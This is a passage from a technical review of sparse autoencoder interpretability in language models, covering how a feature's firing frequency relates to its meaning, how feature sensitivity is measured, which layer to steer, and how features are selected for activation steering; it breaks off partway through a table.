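However, the test is strict. A feature for a person who always appears under the same name could fail, because the name alone would explain its firing. A failure also does not show that a feature tracks form, since features with no clear pattern fail too. The bound covers all features that fire on less than 1% of tokens, so the pass rate could be higher among much rarer features, for example those that fire on 0.001%.

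### Features that specialize in one kind of text

Another way to test whether features respond to form or meaning is to find the features most selective for a category and check whether they still fire when the wording changes. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, does this for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B. It uses 688 short texts that express the same ideas in different forms, such as "5x3", "Five times three" and "Five multiplied by three".

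For each form of each topic, the author picked the five "specialist" features that best distinguished those texts from texts on other topics. If specialists tracked meaning, different forms of the same topic should share them. The author measured this overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of specialists two forms share divided by the total number of distinct specialists across both. The average was 0.15 in GPT-2 small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 9B, and about a third of the 19 pairs of forms shared no specialists. The author concludes that specialists mostly detect syntax, which here includes notation, emoji and even the choice between French and German.

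Some of the specialist features probably follow a topic from one form to another. Two lists of five features with a similarity of 0.15 to 0.18 share roughly 1.3 to 1.5 features, whereas two random lists from a dictionary of 24,576 would almost never share even one.

When the author compared the activations of all features instead of just the specialists, texts grouped by topic. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine similarity was 0.50 for texts on the same topic in different forms and 0.14 for texts on different topics. So meaning may be spread over many features even when the most selective ones track form. But some of the matched texts share nearly all their words, such as "I'm planning a trip to Japan" and "He's planning a trip to Japan", so part of this similarity may come from form.

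The author chose specialists for their contrast between categories, regardless of how rare they were. A specialist for Python code could fire often in a corpus with a lot of code. The result is evidence that selective features often track form, but only indirect evidence about rare features.

### Why a feature's frequency differs from its concept's

Even when a feature clearly stands for a concept, it can be much rarer than the concept. Let $c$ be the share of tokens on which the concept is present, $s$ the share of those tokens on which the feature fires (its sensitivity), and $q$ the share of the feature's firings that fall on the concept. Both $c\,s$ and $p\,q$ give the share of tokens on which the concept is present and the feature fires, so the feature's frequency is

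$$p = \frac{c\,s}{q}$$

The earlier calculation for Arabic script is an example of this. A feature fires as often as its concept appears only if $s$ and $q$ are equal. A feature that never fires without its concept but misses half of the concept's instances fires half as often as the concept appears.

One reason for low sensitivity is feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their SAE with 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. If the eleven shared the original feature's firings equally, each would fire one eleventh as often, even though the text mentioned San Francisco just as often.

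Another reason is absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one does. In Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, the example is a math feature that fails to fire on algebra because an algebra feature fires instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose 1% of tokens are about math, including 0.4% about algebra:

| | Math feature fires on | Algebra feature fires on | Contribution to L0 |
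|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.014 |
| With absorption | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.010 |

If the algebra feature's decoder direction also includes the math direction, the math feature can stay off on algebra tokens without changing the reconstruction. The SAE then uses one fewer active feature on each of those tokens. Dorrell's condition for an optimal dictionary leads to the same outcome, because it rules out any feature that fires only when another feature is also firing. The math feature then fires less often than math occurs, and anyone who steers with it or ablates it will miss algebra.

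### Measuring how often features miss

Splitting and absorption are specific causes of missed instances. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity whatever the cause:

1. They collected 15 short passages on which a feature fired, from a sample of 2 million tokens.
2. They asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten similar passages, without giving it a description of the feature.
3. They counted the share of new passages on which the feature fired.

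Working from examples avoids a common problem with labels. If a feature's label is too broad, it seems to miss instances that fall outside what the feature actually represents.

They applied the method to the Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poorly generated passages probably don't explain these failures. In a blind check of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature, people rated 79% indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

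The correlation between sensitivity and frequency was −0.06, so frequency explains less than 1% of the variation in sensitivity. Among the features tested, rare ones were about as reliable as common ones.

That result leaves out two groups of features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with too few examples, which removed those firing on less than about 0.00075% of tokens (the average in this SAE is about 0.01%). They also dropped features that often failed to fire once they cut the examples to about 20 tokens. In the SAEs with 1 million features, this removed 79% of those tested. A feature that needs a longer passage before it fires is a good candidate for tracking meaning, so the result may apply more to features for words and short phrases than to features for topics.

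### Which concepts get a feature

Some concepts have no feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues searched for features representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They put each concept's name at the end of a short prompt and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

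The more often a name occurred in text like the SAE's training data, the more likely it was to have a feature. Wider SAEs also had features for rarer concepts. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The three SAEs had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features, so the widest could represent concepts about twelve times as rare as the narrowest could. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with around a billion live features.

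The frequencies are approximate because they come from a text search for the name, which also counts the verb "lead" as the metal. A missing feature does not mean the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the widest SAE. General features can also combine to identify something specific. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and one for New York State would be enough to identify New York City.

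This is the best evidence that wide dictionaries contain features for rare and specific concepts. But Templeton and colleagues started from concepts and looked for matching features. Someone who starts from a rare feature and asks what it means may well find something other than a concept.

### Features for single words

Single-word features show how specific a feature can be while mainly tracking form. Cho and colleagues searched 3.9 million features from six language models. To qualify, a feature had to meet three criteria based on the 20 tokens that activated it most:

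- The strongest activation was clearly above the next one, by at least 30% of its own value.
- At least 60% of the 20 were the same word, ignoring capital letters.
- The word was complete, which excluded fragments such as "ing".

In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualified, 331 of them in layer 0. The 364 are 0.12% of the features in all 12 layers, though Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide by the number of features in one layer. Without the complete-word requirement, 4,227 features would have qualified.

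The words are mostly of middling frequency. The table compares single-word features in layer 0 with the other features there, according to how the token that activates each most ranks by frequency:

| Frequency rank of the token | Single-word features | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% |
| Below 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% |

Tokens ranked 1,000 to 10,000 are 2.5 times as common among single-word features. Cho and colleagues suggest that these tokens are frequent enough to justify their own features, while the most frequent words depend more on context. That would fit the relation between concept frequency and width, but part of the difference may come from how the features were selected, because only single-word features had to fire on complete words.

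A feature that responds to a word of middling frequency is still rare. Under Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, each of these tokens would make up only about 0.001% to 0.01% of text. Selecting rare features will therefore turn up many that respond to a word and its inflections.

### What happens when a single-word feature is removed

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these features. Their earlier criteria detected almost none in Llama Scope, so they instead selected features in each layer whose decoder direction was unusually close to the embedding of one token, the vector with which the model first represents that token. This method never selects more than 1% of a layer's features, so its counts are a poor measure of how common these features are.

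They then removed each feature wherever it fired and recorded how the model's score for that token as the next token changed. As controls, they used random features with a similar average activation. "Recovery" in the table is the share of features whose token stayed within twice its original rank or within the top five. For this measure, they read predictions directly from the layer where they intervened.

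| Model and SAEs | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
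| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Removing single-word features lowered the score significantly more than removing controls in 178 of 208 layers. Most of the effects are tiny, though; a change of −0.002 lowers a token's odds by about 0.2%. The test is also narrow, because it only scores the same word coming next. When a feature for "triangle" fires, the model has just read "triangle", and the test scores "triangle" as the next word. A feature could matter a great deal for understanding triangles without affecting that score.

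Cho and colleagues report that the damage from removing a feature grows with depth in Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, where the average drop rises from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last. Removing a feature in an early layer disturbs later layers more, while removing one in a late layer affects the output more directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the drop is largest at layer 1, at 1.83, and shrinks to 0.28 by layer 29.

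They also conclude that Llama Scope features are redundant, because other features make up for the loss and the token's rank recovers. However, the median drop in score on Llama-3.1-8B is by far the largest in the table. A token near the top of the ranking can lose much of its score and stay in the top five, so high recovery may partly reflect how highly the tokens ranked at the start.

Comparisons within the same language model give better evidence that the training method matters. On two Gemma models, Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of features for the same token from BatchTopK and Gemma Scope SAEs. Removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU. But in a closer comparison of activation functions at one layer, JumpReLU features had the larger effect, at 311 places compared with 200 for TopK.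 The activation function alone cannot explain the difference between the two SAE families, which leaves factors such as training data and width as possible explanations.

The average drop in score also depended on sparsity. In TopK SAEs at the same layer, it was 0.15 with 25 active features per token and 0.04 with 100. So even when a feature has an obvious meaning, its importance to the model's output depends on how the SAE was trained.

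### Comparing features of equal frequency

Differences in firing frequency can distort comparisons between groups of features. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with 1 million. Features in wider SAEs also fire less often, so their rarity might have explained the fall.

To check this, they weighted the features so that every SAE had the same distribution of frequencies. A feature's weight is the average share of features in its frequency band across all the SAEs, divided by the share in its own SAE. For example, if a band contains 60% of one SAE's features but 50% on average, each feature in it gets a weight of 0.83. Sensitivity still fell with width after this correction, so something other than frequency must be involved. Splitting and absorption are plausible causes.

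Features matched by firing frequency can still differ in how their firings cluster within documents. If they come from SAEs of different widths, the same frequency can also be average in the wider SAE and well below average in the narrower one.

In their ablation experiments, Cho and colleagues matched controls on activation strength and measured them at positions where the single-word feature fired. A random feature is inactive at nearly all of those positions. If they removed only the control's contribution, there was usually nothing to remove, which would explain why the controls' median effect was practically zero. Matching controls on frequency would not solve this, since two unrelated features that each fire on 0.01% of tokens fire together on only one token in 100 million. A fairer control would be another feature active on the same token at a similar strength.

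### How far rarity predicts meaning

A feature for a specific subject will nearly always be rare in a general corpus, because any one subject takes up little of the text. But rarity is weak evidence that a feature represents a specific subject, because single-word detectors, fragments of split features and features that failed in training are also rare. The common summary that rare features carry specific meanings is probably persuasive because anyone who looks up the frequency of a striking topic feature will find that it is low.

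Rarer features also tend to get higher interpretability scores, but a high score only shows that a feature is easy to describe, which doesn't mean it represents a topic. For example, "fires on the word triangle" is an excellent explanation of a feature that tracks only the form of the word.

A direct test would sample equal numbers of features from several frequency bands of one SAE and use the blind classification to sort them into form, meaning or no clear pattern. Until someone does that, a feature's low frequency is a good reason to rule out broad signals such as word class, but it gives little reason to expect that the feature represents a topic.

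## Choosing the layer to steer

Activation frequency helps little in choosing a layer, because the share of dense features stays flat through most of Gemma 2 2B. But features do represent different things at different depths. Features for word forms and grammar tend to peak in the first half of a model, and features for reasoning strategies seem easier to find and use in the second half. The evidence on topic features is mixed, and the best layer for a task in one model is a poor guide to the best layer in another, so testing two or three depths is worthwhile.

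### What a layer must provide

The steered layer has to contain the wanted feature, which rules out layers where the model has not yet computed the concept. For example, a model can't represent a remark as ironic until it has combined the remark with its context.

The layer must also be early enough for later computation to turn the feature into more than a change in the odds of single words. After the last layer, only normalization and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ remain. Apart from the rescaling, adding $\alpha d$ there changes the logits by the same vector, $\alpha W_U d$, in every context. If $\alpha d$ is added earlier, later MLPs can combine it with the context, and attention can carry it to later positions. For example, steering with a "France" feature in a middle layer might change which facts the model recalls, while steering with it after the last layer can only make certain words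 more likely.

### Grammar in the first half

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, studied 145 linguistic phenomena in Llama-3.1-8B, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, with an SAE at each of its 32 layers. For each phenomenon, they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally edited versions that do not, such as "eats" in place of "is eaten". They then estimated two probabilities for each SAE feature: that adding the phenomenon switches the feature on ($PS$), and that removing it switches the feature off ($PN$). They ranked features by the harmonic mean of the two,

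$$FRC = \frac{2\,PS\,PN}{PS + PN}$$

which is low if either probability is low. GPT-4o then checked the ten best candidates.

They use the results to divide the model into four bands: morphology and core syntax in layers 0 to 2, complex syntax in layers 3 to 8, pragmatics (such as politeness) in layers 8 to 15, and deep semantics and rhetoric in layers 16 to 31. The bands are rough. In all four areas of language, the features' maximum activations rise with depth. For English morphology, the average maximum rises from 0.03 at layer 0 to 1.89 at layer 30. Strong activation therefore does not show where a phenomenon belongs.

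Their steering tests don't follow the bands either. They set a feature's activation to 10 and had GPT-4o judge whether the phenomenon became more prominent in the output, with random features from the same layer as a control.

| Phenomenon | Band for its type | Layer steered | More prominent, chosen features | More prominent, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0–2 | 8 | 12% | 4% |
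| Linking verb | 0–8 | 18 | 52% | 24% |
| Causality | 16–31 | 22 | 32% | 20% |
| Simile | 16–31 | 26 | 72% | 52% |
| Politeness | 8–15 | 31 | 60% | 32% |

Linking verbs and politeness show the largest gains over random features, 28 percentage points each, and both were steered at layers well outside their bands. Jing and colleagues report only one layer per phenomenon here, so we can't tell whether a layer inside the band would have worked better.

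Harel-Canada and Sahai found a similar order in Gemma 2. They compared the SAE activations of 46,579 sentence pairs covering 104 phenomena, 90 of them taken from *LinguaLens*. Morphology peaked in earlier layers than syntactic alternations, such as active and passive voice. The peaks ranged from layer 2 to 14 in the 2B model and from layer 2 to 22 in the 9B model, ending just past the middle of each.

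They also steered at these layers to watermark text, adding each direction at its own layer. To detect the watermark, they ran the finished text through the model again without steering and identified all the watermarked texts at a false positive rate of about 2.3%. The steering must therefore have changed the sentences themselves. This is good evidence that steering grammar works at early and middle layers, although they combined many features and did not compare the peak layers with others.

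### Reasoning strategies in the second half

For more abstract targets, the evidence points to later layers. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, looked for features that make a model adopt one of five strategies, such as backtracking or verifying an answer by another method. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features at several layers of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and searched in two steps:

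1. They multiplied each decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and kept the feature if at least two of the ten tokens it promoted most were keywords for the strategy.
2. They steered with each remaining feature and had a language model judge whether the continuation showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered one.

Few features passed the first step at layers 0, 3, 7 and 11, but many did at layers 23, 27, 31 and 35. This count probably misses some relevant features in the early layers, because multiplying a direction from layer 7 by the unembedding matrix skips the 28 layers in between. A feature that triggers backtracking through those layers could therefore fail the keyword test.

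The steering results are better evidence. The three best features in each layer gave poor control in shallow layers and strong, fairly stable control beyond layer 20. Fang and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each feature, lowering it until the output stopped repeating itself, so the difference between layers does not come from using the same strength everywhere.

However, the three best features came from pools of very different sizes. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% at every layer. The three best of 6 features would average 71%, while the three best of 300 would average 99%. Part of the advantage of late layers could come from having more candidates to choose from.

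Steering still worked well at the last layer, where it can only add fixed bonuses to token scores. Fang and colleagues ran their main experiments there, on Qwen3-8B and a Llama model trained to reason. Averaged over both models and all five strategies, steering succeeded in 76% of cases on competition math and 87% on graduate-level science questions. Directly boosting the scores of the strategy's keywords succeeded in only 41% and 49%, respectively.

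One likely reason is that a decoder direction shifts the whole vocabulary, while keyword boosting shifts only a few words. In one example, boosting "another" produced the phrase "m=another value", and the model went on checking values of $m$ as before. Steering with the feature produced a sentence that proposed a different approach. Once such a sentence is in the context, the model tends to follow it. Steering at a very late layer can therefore work for a strategy that begins with a recognizable phrase, but it is less likely to work for a target with no typical opening.

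### Layers 10 and 20 on math problems

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, compared steering at layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each layer, they trained a separate small network to pick one SAE feature to amplify at each generated token, with a reward for correct answers.

Cho and colleagues describe eight problems where steering at one layer led to the right answer and steering at the other led to a wrong one. Layer 10 gave the right answer on three, which involved counting items or simple arithmetic. Layer 20 gave the right answer on the other five, which involved several steps, a choice between options, or variables. They interpret this as a shift from concrete, syntactic features to abstract, semantic ones.

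Eight selected examples are weak evidence for the proposed pattern of form at earlier layers and content at later ones, and the features' labels don't fit it well. At layer 10, a feature labeled "emotional relationships" produced the right formula for a speed problem. At layer 20, a "code formatting" feature helped with a problem about bus passengers but failed on one about toys. These labels would suggest the reverse, with content at layer 10 and form at layer 20.

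The study also reports the best layer for each of several benchmarks. Seven of them cover both language models:

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 24 | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 25 | 26 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 8 | 25 |
| BBQ, ambiguous (social bias) | 5 | 7 |
| BBQ, disambiguated (social bias) | 5 | 30 |
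| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 21 | 5 |
| XSTest (answering harmless requests) | 12 | 23 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.1, so the best layer in one model barely predicts the best layer in the other. Some of the disagreement is probably noise. On three of the seven benchmarks, the gain in Gemma was under half a percentage point, so the best layer there may have come out ahead by chance.

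Cho and colleagues suggest steering early layers for format and later ones for meaning, citing layer 5 for BBQ and layer 24 for MMLU. The MMLU result is weak evidence for this, because steering the late layer mainly corrected the format of the answers. It raised accuracy by 3.3 points, mostly by stopping the model from giving invalid answers such as an asterisk. When the researchers restricted the output to the four answer letters, accuracy was 55.2% without steering and 55.6% with it. The best layer also changed under this restriction, which shows that it depends heavily on the exact target.

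### Why ScopeSAE points to shallow layers

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, present results that seem to contradict the usual order. They trained a single SAE on activations from several layers of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. For each token, they picked one layer between 3 and 11 and gave the SAE only that layer's vector. The score for layer $l$ is

$$s_l = g_l \cdot h_l$$

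where $h_l$ is the residual-stream vector and $g_l$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the next token with respect to it. This estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the vector were set to zero. The layer with the highest score wins.

They had GPT-4o sort 100 features into four types, then recorded which layers supplied the tokens that activated those features most strongly. For comparison, the last row gives each layer's share of all tokens.

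| Feature type | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| Concept expressed by different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| Context or discourse pattern | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Punctuation, numbers, syntax or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| All tokens | 36.6% | 26.1% | 37.3% |

About three quarters of the strongest activations of semantic and discourse features come from layers 3 to 5, twice the share for all tokens. These shares count tokens rather than features, which matters because 87% of the features drew all their tokens from one layer. The discourse row may rest on very few features, since GPT-4o put only six in that class when it classified 100 random features to check its agreement with human raters.

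The types are also broader than their names suggest. One "semantic" feature fires on words like "impose" and "enforce", and one "discourse" feature fires on comparison words such as "than". These can be detected largely from the word itself, so it makes sense that an early layer is enough, whereas a simile or a decision to backtrack depends on much more context.

The selection rule also measures something other than where a concept is represented. Llama rescales the residual-stream vector before each sublayer, so making the vector longer doesn't change what the sublayer adds. It follows that a sublayer that adds $u$ to the stream changes the score by very nearly

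$$\Delta s = g \cdot u$$

where $g$ is the gradient just after the sublayer. This is an estimate of how much the addition helps the prediction. The score is therefore a running total, and it peaks where the remaining candidate layers stop helping on balance. If the rule picks layer 3, the concept could still be just as easy to read, and to steer, at layer 9.

The rule picks layers 3 and 11 most often, for 15% and 18% of tokens. Some of its choices may be noise, because a running total of random steps also peaks most often at the ends of its range. Other ways of finding the most relevant layer give different answers. When Zeng and colleagues measured, rather than estimated, the effect of setting the whole vector to zero, layer 3 had the largest effect for every token.

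They don't regard their result as evidence against the usual order, because that order describes what layers encode on average, while their rule finds the state that matters most for one prediction. SAEs trained on single layers show what a layer encodes on average. The 16 SAEs they trained, one per layer, each had between 2,675 and 3,135 interpretable features, so no layer is short of such features overall.

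ScopeSAE chooses a layer for each token, so it could in principle remove the need to pick a fixed one. When Zeng and colleagues amplified features associated with helpful answers, GPT-4o chose the steered response in 62.5% of cases with ScopeSAE, compared with 26% with a TopK SAE at layer 11. But they steered with the TopK SAE only at that layer, which may have been a bad one for this target. ScopeSAE also needs a backward pass to choose the layers. It then adds the feature at the chosen layer, even if it learned that feature mostly from another.

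### A procedure for choosing the layer

The evidence is enough to narrow the search but not to pick a layer in advance. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. **Name the target as format, topic or strategy.** "More formal" is too vague, because it could mean fewer contractions, different subjects or more careful argument.
2. **Shortlist two or three depths.** The table below suggests where to start. For the format of a very short answer, such as a single letter, add a layer near the end.
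3. **Match the SAEs.** Use the same width and a similar L0 at each depth.
4. **Spend the same budget at each depth.** Test the same number of features, chosen by the same rule, with the same number of prompts and strengths. The strengths themselves should differ, since deeper layers usually need larger coefficients. A rule that favors features with high output scores will find more candidates in later layers, so cap the number.
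5. **Compare the winners on new prompts, with random features as a control at each depth.** In the tests by Jing and colleagues, random features made similes more prominent in 52% of cases at layer 26, but made the past tense more prominent in only 4% at layer 8.

| Target | Example | Depths to try, as a share of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Passive voice, past tense | 15%, 35%, 55% |
| Topic | Cooking, tax law | 25%, 50%, 75% |
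| Strategy | Backtracking, checking an answer | 50%, 65%, 85% |

The depths for format and strategy roughly follow the results from Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B. The depths for topics are spread out because the evidence conflicts.

### An invented example

Suppose someone wants a model with 26 layers to ask a clarifying question before it answers. This is a strategy, so they try layers 13, 17 and 22. At each layer, they test ten features at three strengths on 20 prompts, which takes 600 runs. They then test the best combination of feature and strength on 100 new prompts, and random features in another 100 runs. The numbers are invented.

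| | Layer 13 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feature, 20 selection prompts | 45% | 70% | 75% |
| Same feature, 100 new prompts | 31% | 62% | 58% |
| Random features, 100 runs | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gain over random features | 19 points | 48 points | 31 points |

Layer 22 looks best on the selection prompts, but it beats layer 17 by only one prompt out of 20. All three success rates fall on the new prompts, as expected after picking the best of 30 combinations. On those prompts, layers 17 and 22 are four points apart, with a standard error of about seven, so the raw success rates don't show which layer is better.

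Layer 17 looks better than layer 22 when random features are used as a control. At layer 22, even random features often produce a question, perhaps because they disturb the output. The gain over random features is 17 points larger at layer 17, with a standard error of about nine points. That is a good reason to continue with layer 17, but it isn't conclusive. Layer 13 is clearly worse and can be dropped. Testing another few hundred prompts at layers 17 and 22 would probably settle the choice.

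## Selecting features to steer

After choosing a layer, an experimenter usually still has at least 16,000 features to choose from. Activation frequency helps shorten the list, because a frequency ceiling removes broad features and comparing frequencies between two sets of texts finds features connected with the target. However, frequency is a poor guide to which of the remaining features will steer well. Briefly testing each one's effect on the model's output works better.

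A feature's encoder determines when it fires, but steering uses its decoder vector. A feature can therefore detect something reliably even if adding its vector has little effect on later layers.

### Dropping frequent features

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, use a frequency ceiling while combining several features into one steering vector:

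1. They write a few short texts that show the target, such as declarations of love, and a few that don't.
2. They average each feature's activation over all tokens in each set and subtract the second average from the first.
3. They set the difference to zero for every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens, and for every feature that is most active on the BOS token.
4. They keep the features with the largest remaining differences, eight at most. A linear model that predicts how steering changes each feature then turns them into a vector.

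They introduced the ceiling because frequent features tended to dominate the differences while revealing little about the target. The reason is that an average over all tokens mixes frequency with strength. If feature $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens with an average strength $a_i$ when active, the difference between the target texts (+) and the others (−) is

$$v_i = p_i^{+}a_i^{+} - p_i^{-}a_i^{-}$$

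Suppose a dense feature fires on half the tokens in both the target texts and the other texts, with an average strength of 10 in the target texts and 9 in the others. The difference in its mean activation over all tokens is 0.5. For a topic feature that fires on 2% of the target tokens with a strength of 20, and never in the other texts, the difference is 0.4. The dense feature ranks higher even though it fires almost as strongly in the other texts.

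The BOS filter removes features that Soo and colleagues found often caused artifacts in the generated text and did little to steer it toward the target. These features may have been shortlisted because the texts differed in length. Nothing comes before the BOS token, so a BOS feature has the same activation there in every text. If that activation is 60, its average is 6 in a text of 10 tokens and 5 in a text of 12. This difference of 1, due only to length, could put the feature on the shortlist, since the ten largest differences for "love" range from 1.0 to 3.1. Leaving the BOS token out of the average would prevent this.

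Soo and colleagues tested the method on nine targets, including anger, French and weddings, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 1 on how well it showed the target and on how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two ratings.

| Steering vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of one feature | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Average difference in raw activations | 0.22 | 0.27 |
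| One feature, converted with the linear model | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Several filtered features, converted with the linear model | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The full method did best on eight of the nine targets in the 2B model, but on only four in the 9B model. Most of the gain over a plain decoder direction comes from the linear model, which doesn't depend on how often features fire. The last two rows differ in more than the filters, because Soo and colleagues also chose the best number of features for each target. They did not test the method without its filters, so it's unclear whether the ceiling helps.

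Small differences between these scores mean little. For anger in the 9B model, the best number of features was one, so the last two methods used the same vector, yet they scored 0.21 and 0.24.

The frequency ceiling also lets through features that seem to track grammatical form rather than meaning. In the filtered vector for conspiracy theories, one of the largest features is labeled as tracking occurrences of "the". That word makes up roughly 5% of English text, so a feature that fired on every instance would exceed the ceiling. This one either fires on a minority of instances or has the wrong label. The vector for love includes a feature for conjunctions and another for forms of "to be".

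### Why the ceiling should depend on the SAE

Soo and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 features. With an L0 of 70, which is typical for Gemma Scope SAEs of this width, the average feature fires on 0.43% of tokens, so a ceiling of 1% is only 2.3 times the average. If the firing frequencies are roughly log-normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 in base-10 log units, the ceiling removes 6% to 9% of the features, but those features account for 44% to 78% of all firings.

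In a wider or sparser SAE, the same ceiling is much looser. To make it equally strict, one can set it at a fixed multiple $c$ of the average frequency:

$$\theta = c\,\frac{L_0}{M}$$

where $M$ is the width. The last column below uses the multiple that corresponds to 1% in the first row.

| SAE | Average frequency | 1% as a multiple of the average | Equally strict ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features, L0 of 70 | 0.43% | 2.3 | 1% |
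| 65,536 features, L0 of 70 | 0.11% | 9.4 | 0.25% |
| Narrow Llama Scope (32,768, L0 of 50) | 0.15% | 6.6 | 0.36% |
| Wide Llama Scope (131,072, L0 of 50) | 0.04% | 26 | 0.09% |

Although a feature that fires on 1% of text is equally broad in any SAE, wider SAEs tend to split broad features into narrower ones. If a word-class feature that fires on 5% of tokens splits into ten, each piece fires on about 0.5% and falls below a fixed ceiling, even though it still tracks word class. A scaled ceiling excludes more of these pieces. There is no evidence that 2.3 is the right multiple, so it is only a starting point.

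A low ceiling on firing frequency suits narrow topics better than grammar or style. Past-tense verbs are common in ordinary text, so a good past-tense feature may well fire on more than 1% of tokens, in which case a 1% ceiling would exclude it. Dense features can also affect content, as the context-binding features in Gemma 2 2B do.

### Comparing frequencies between two sets of texts

A ceiling only removes features, so researchers find candidates by comparing how often each feature fires on task text and on comparison text. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) use this comparison to look for features that control personality traits. For each of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion, they had a language model write 500 pairs of sentences. Each pair describes how two people react to the same situation, one who scores high on the trait and one who scores low.

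The matching matters because a feature for the situation, or for the sentence structure, should fire equally often on both sides and cancel out. What remains is

$$\Delta_i = \left|P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{high}) - P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{low})\right|$$

Zhang and colleagues counted the sentences in which a feature fires at least once, rather than the tokens it fires on. They kept features whose counts differed by at least 80 sentences out of 500 between the two sets and that were active in at least 20% of the sentences in one set. The features they used still met both conditions after a language model paraphrased all the sentences, so these features don't depend on one particular wording.

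### Differences favor mid-frequency features, ratios favor rare ones

The same two frequencies can give very different rankings. Take three invented features:

| Feature | Task text | Comparison text | Difference in points | Ratio | Difference when counting 25-token sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 94% | 1 | 1.01 | 0 |
| B | 40% | 5% | 35 | 8 | 28 |
| C | 3% | 0.01% | 3 | 300 | 53 |

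B has by far the largest difference. A feature's difference cannot exceed its frequency on task text, so C could score at most 3 points, even if it never fired on comparison text. A feature that fires on nearly all text also has a small difference, because it fires on most of the comparison text too. The highest-scoring features therefore tend to be those that fire at intermediate frequencies.

The ratio ranks C first because a rare feature can have a tiny denominator, but such a small rate is hard to measure. In 10,000 comparison tokens, C fires once on average and has a 37% chance of not firing at all, which would make the ratio infinite. Features unrelated to the task can also get large ratios by luck. Suppose 5,000 features each fire on 0.02% of tokens in both sets. With 10,000 tokens in each set, about 36 of these features would fire at least five times on task text and never on comparison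 text. Adding a small constant to both counts avoids division by zero, but requiring a minimum number of firings is more reliable.

The last column shows the result of counting per sentence, assuming that firings are independent. B fires in every task sentence and 72% of comparison sentences, while C fires in 53% of task sentences and 0.25% of comparison sentences. C therefore scores higher than B, even though the score is still the difference between the two rates. The sentences that Zhang and colleagues used are about this long, so their count favors rarer features than the same formula would with tokens.

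A reasonable compromise is to require at least 30 firings on task text and a ratio of at least 3, then take the best candidates from both rankings. With 10,000 tokens in each set, this rule drops A and keeps B and C.

### A strong contrast does not guarantee an effect

Zhang and colleagues give three examples of how contrast and steering can come apart in a distilled DeepSeek model based on Llama-3.1-8B:

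| Feature | High-trait sentences | Low-trait sentences | Difference in points | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, layer 9 | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4 | Subtle |
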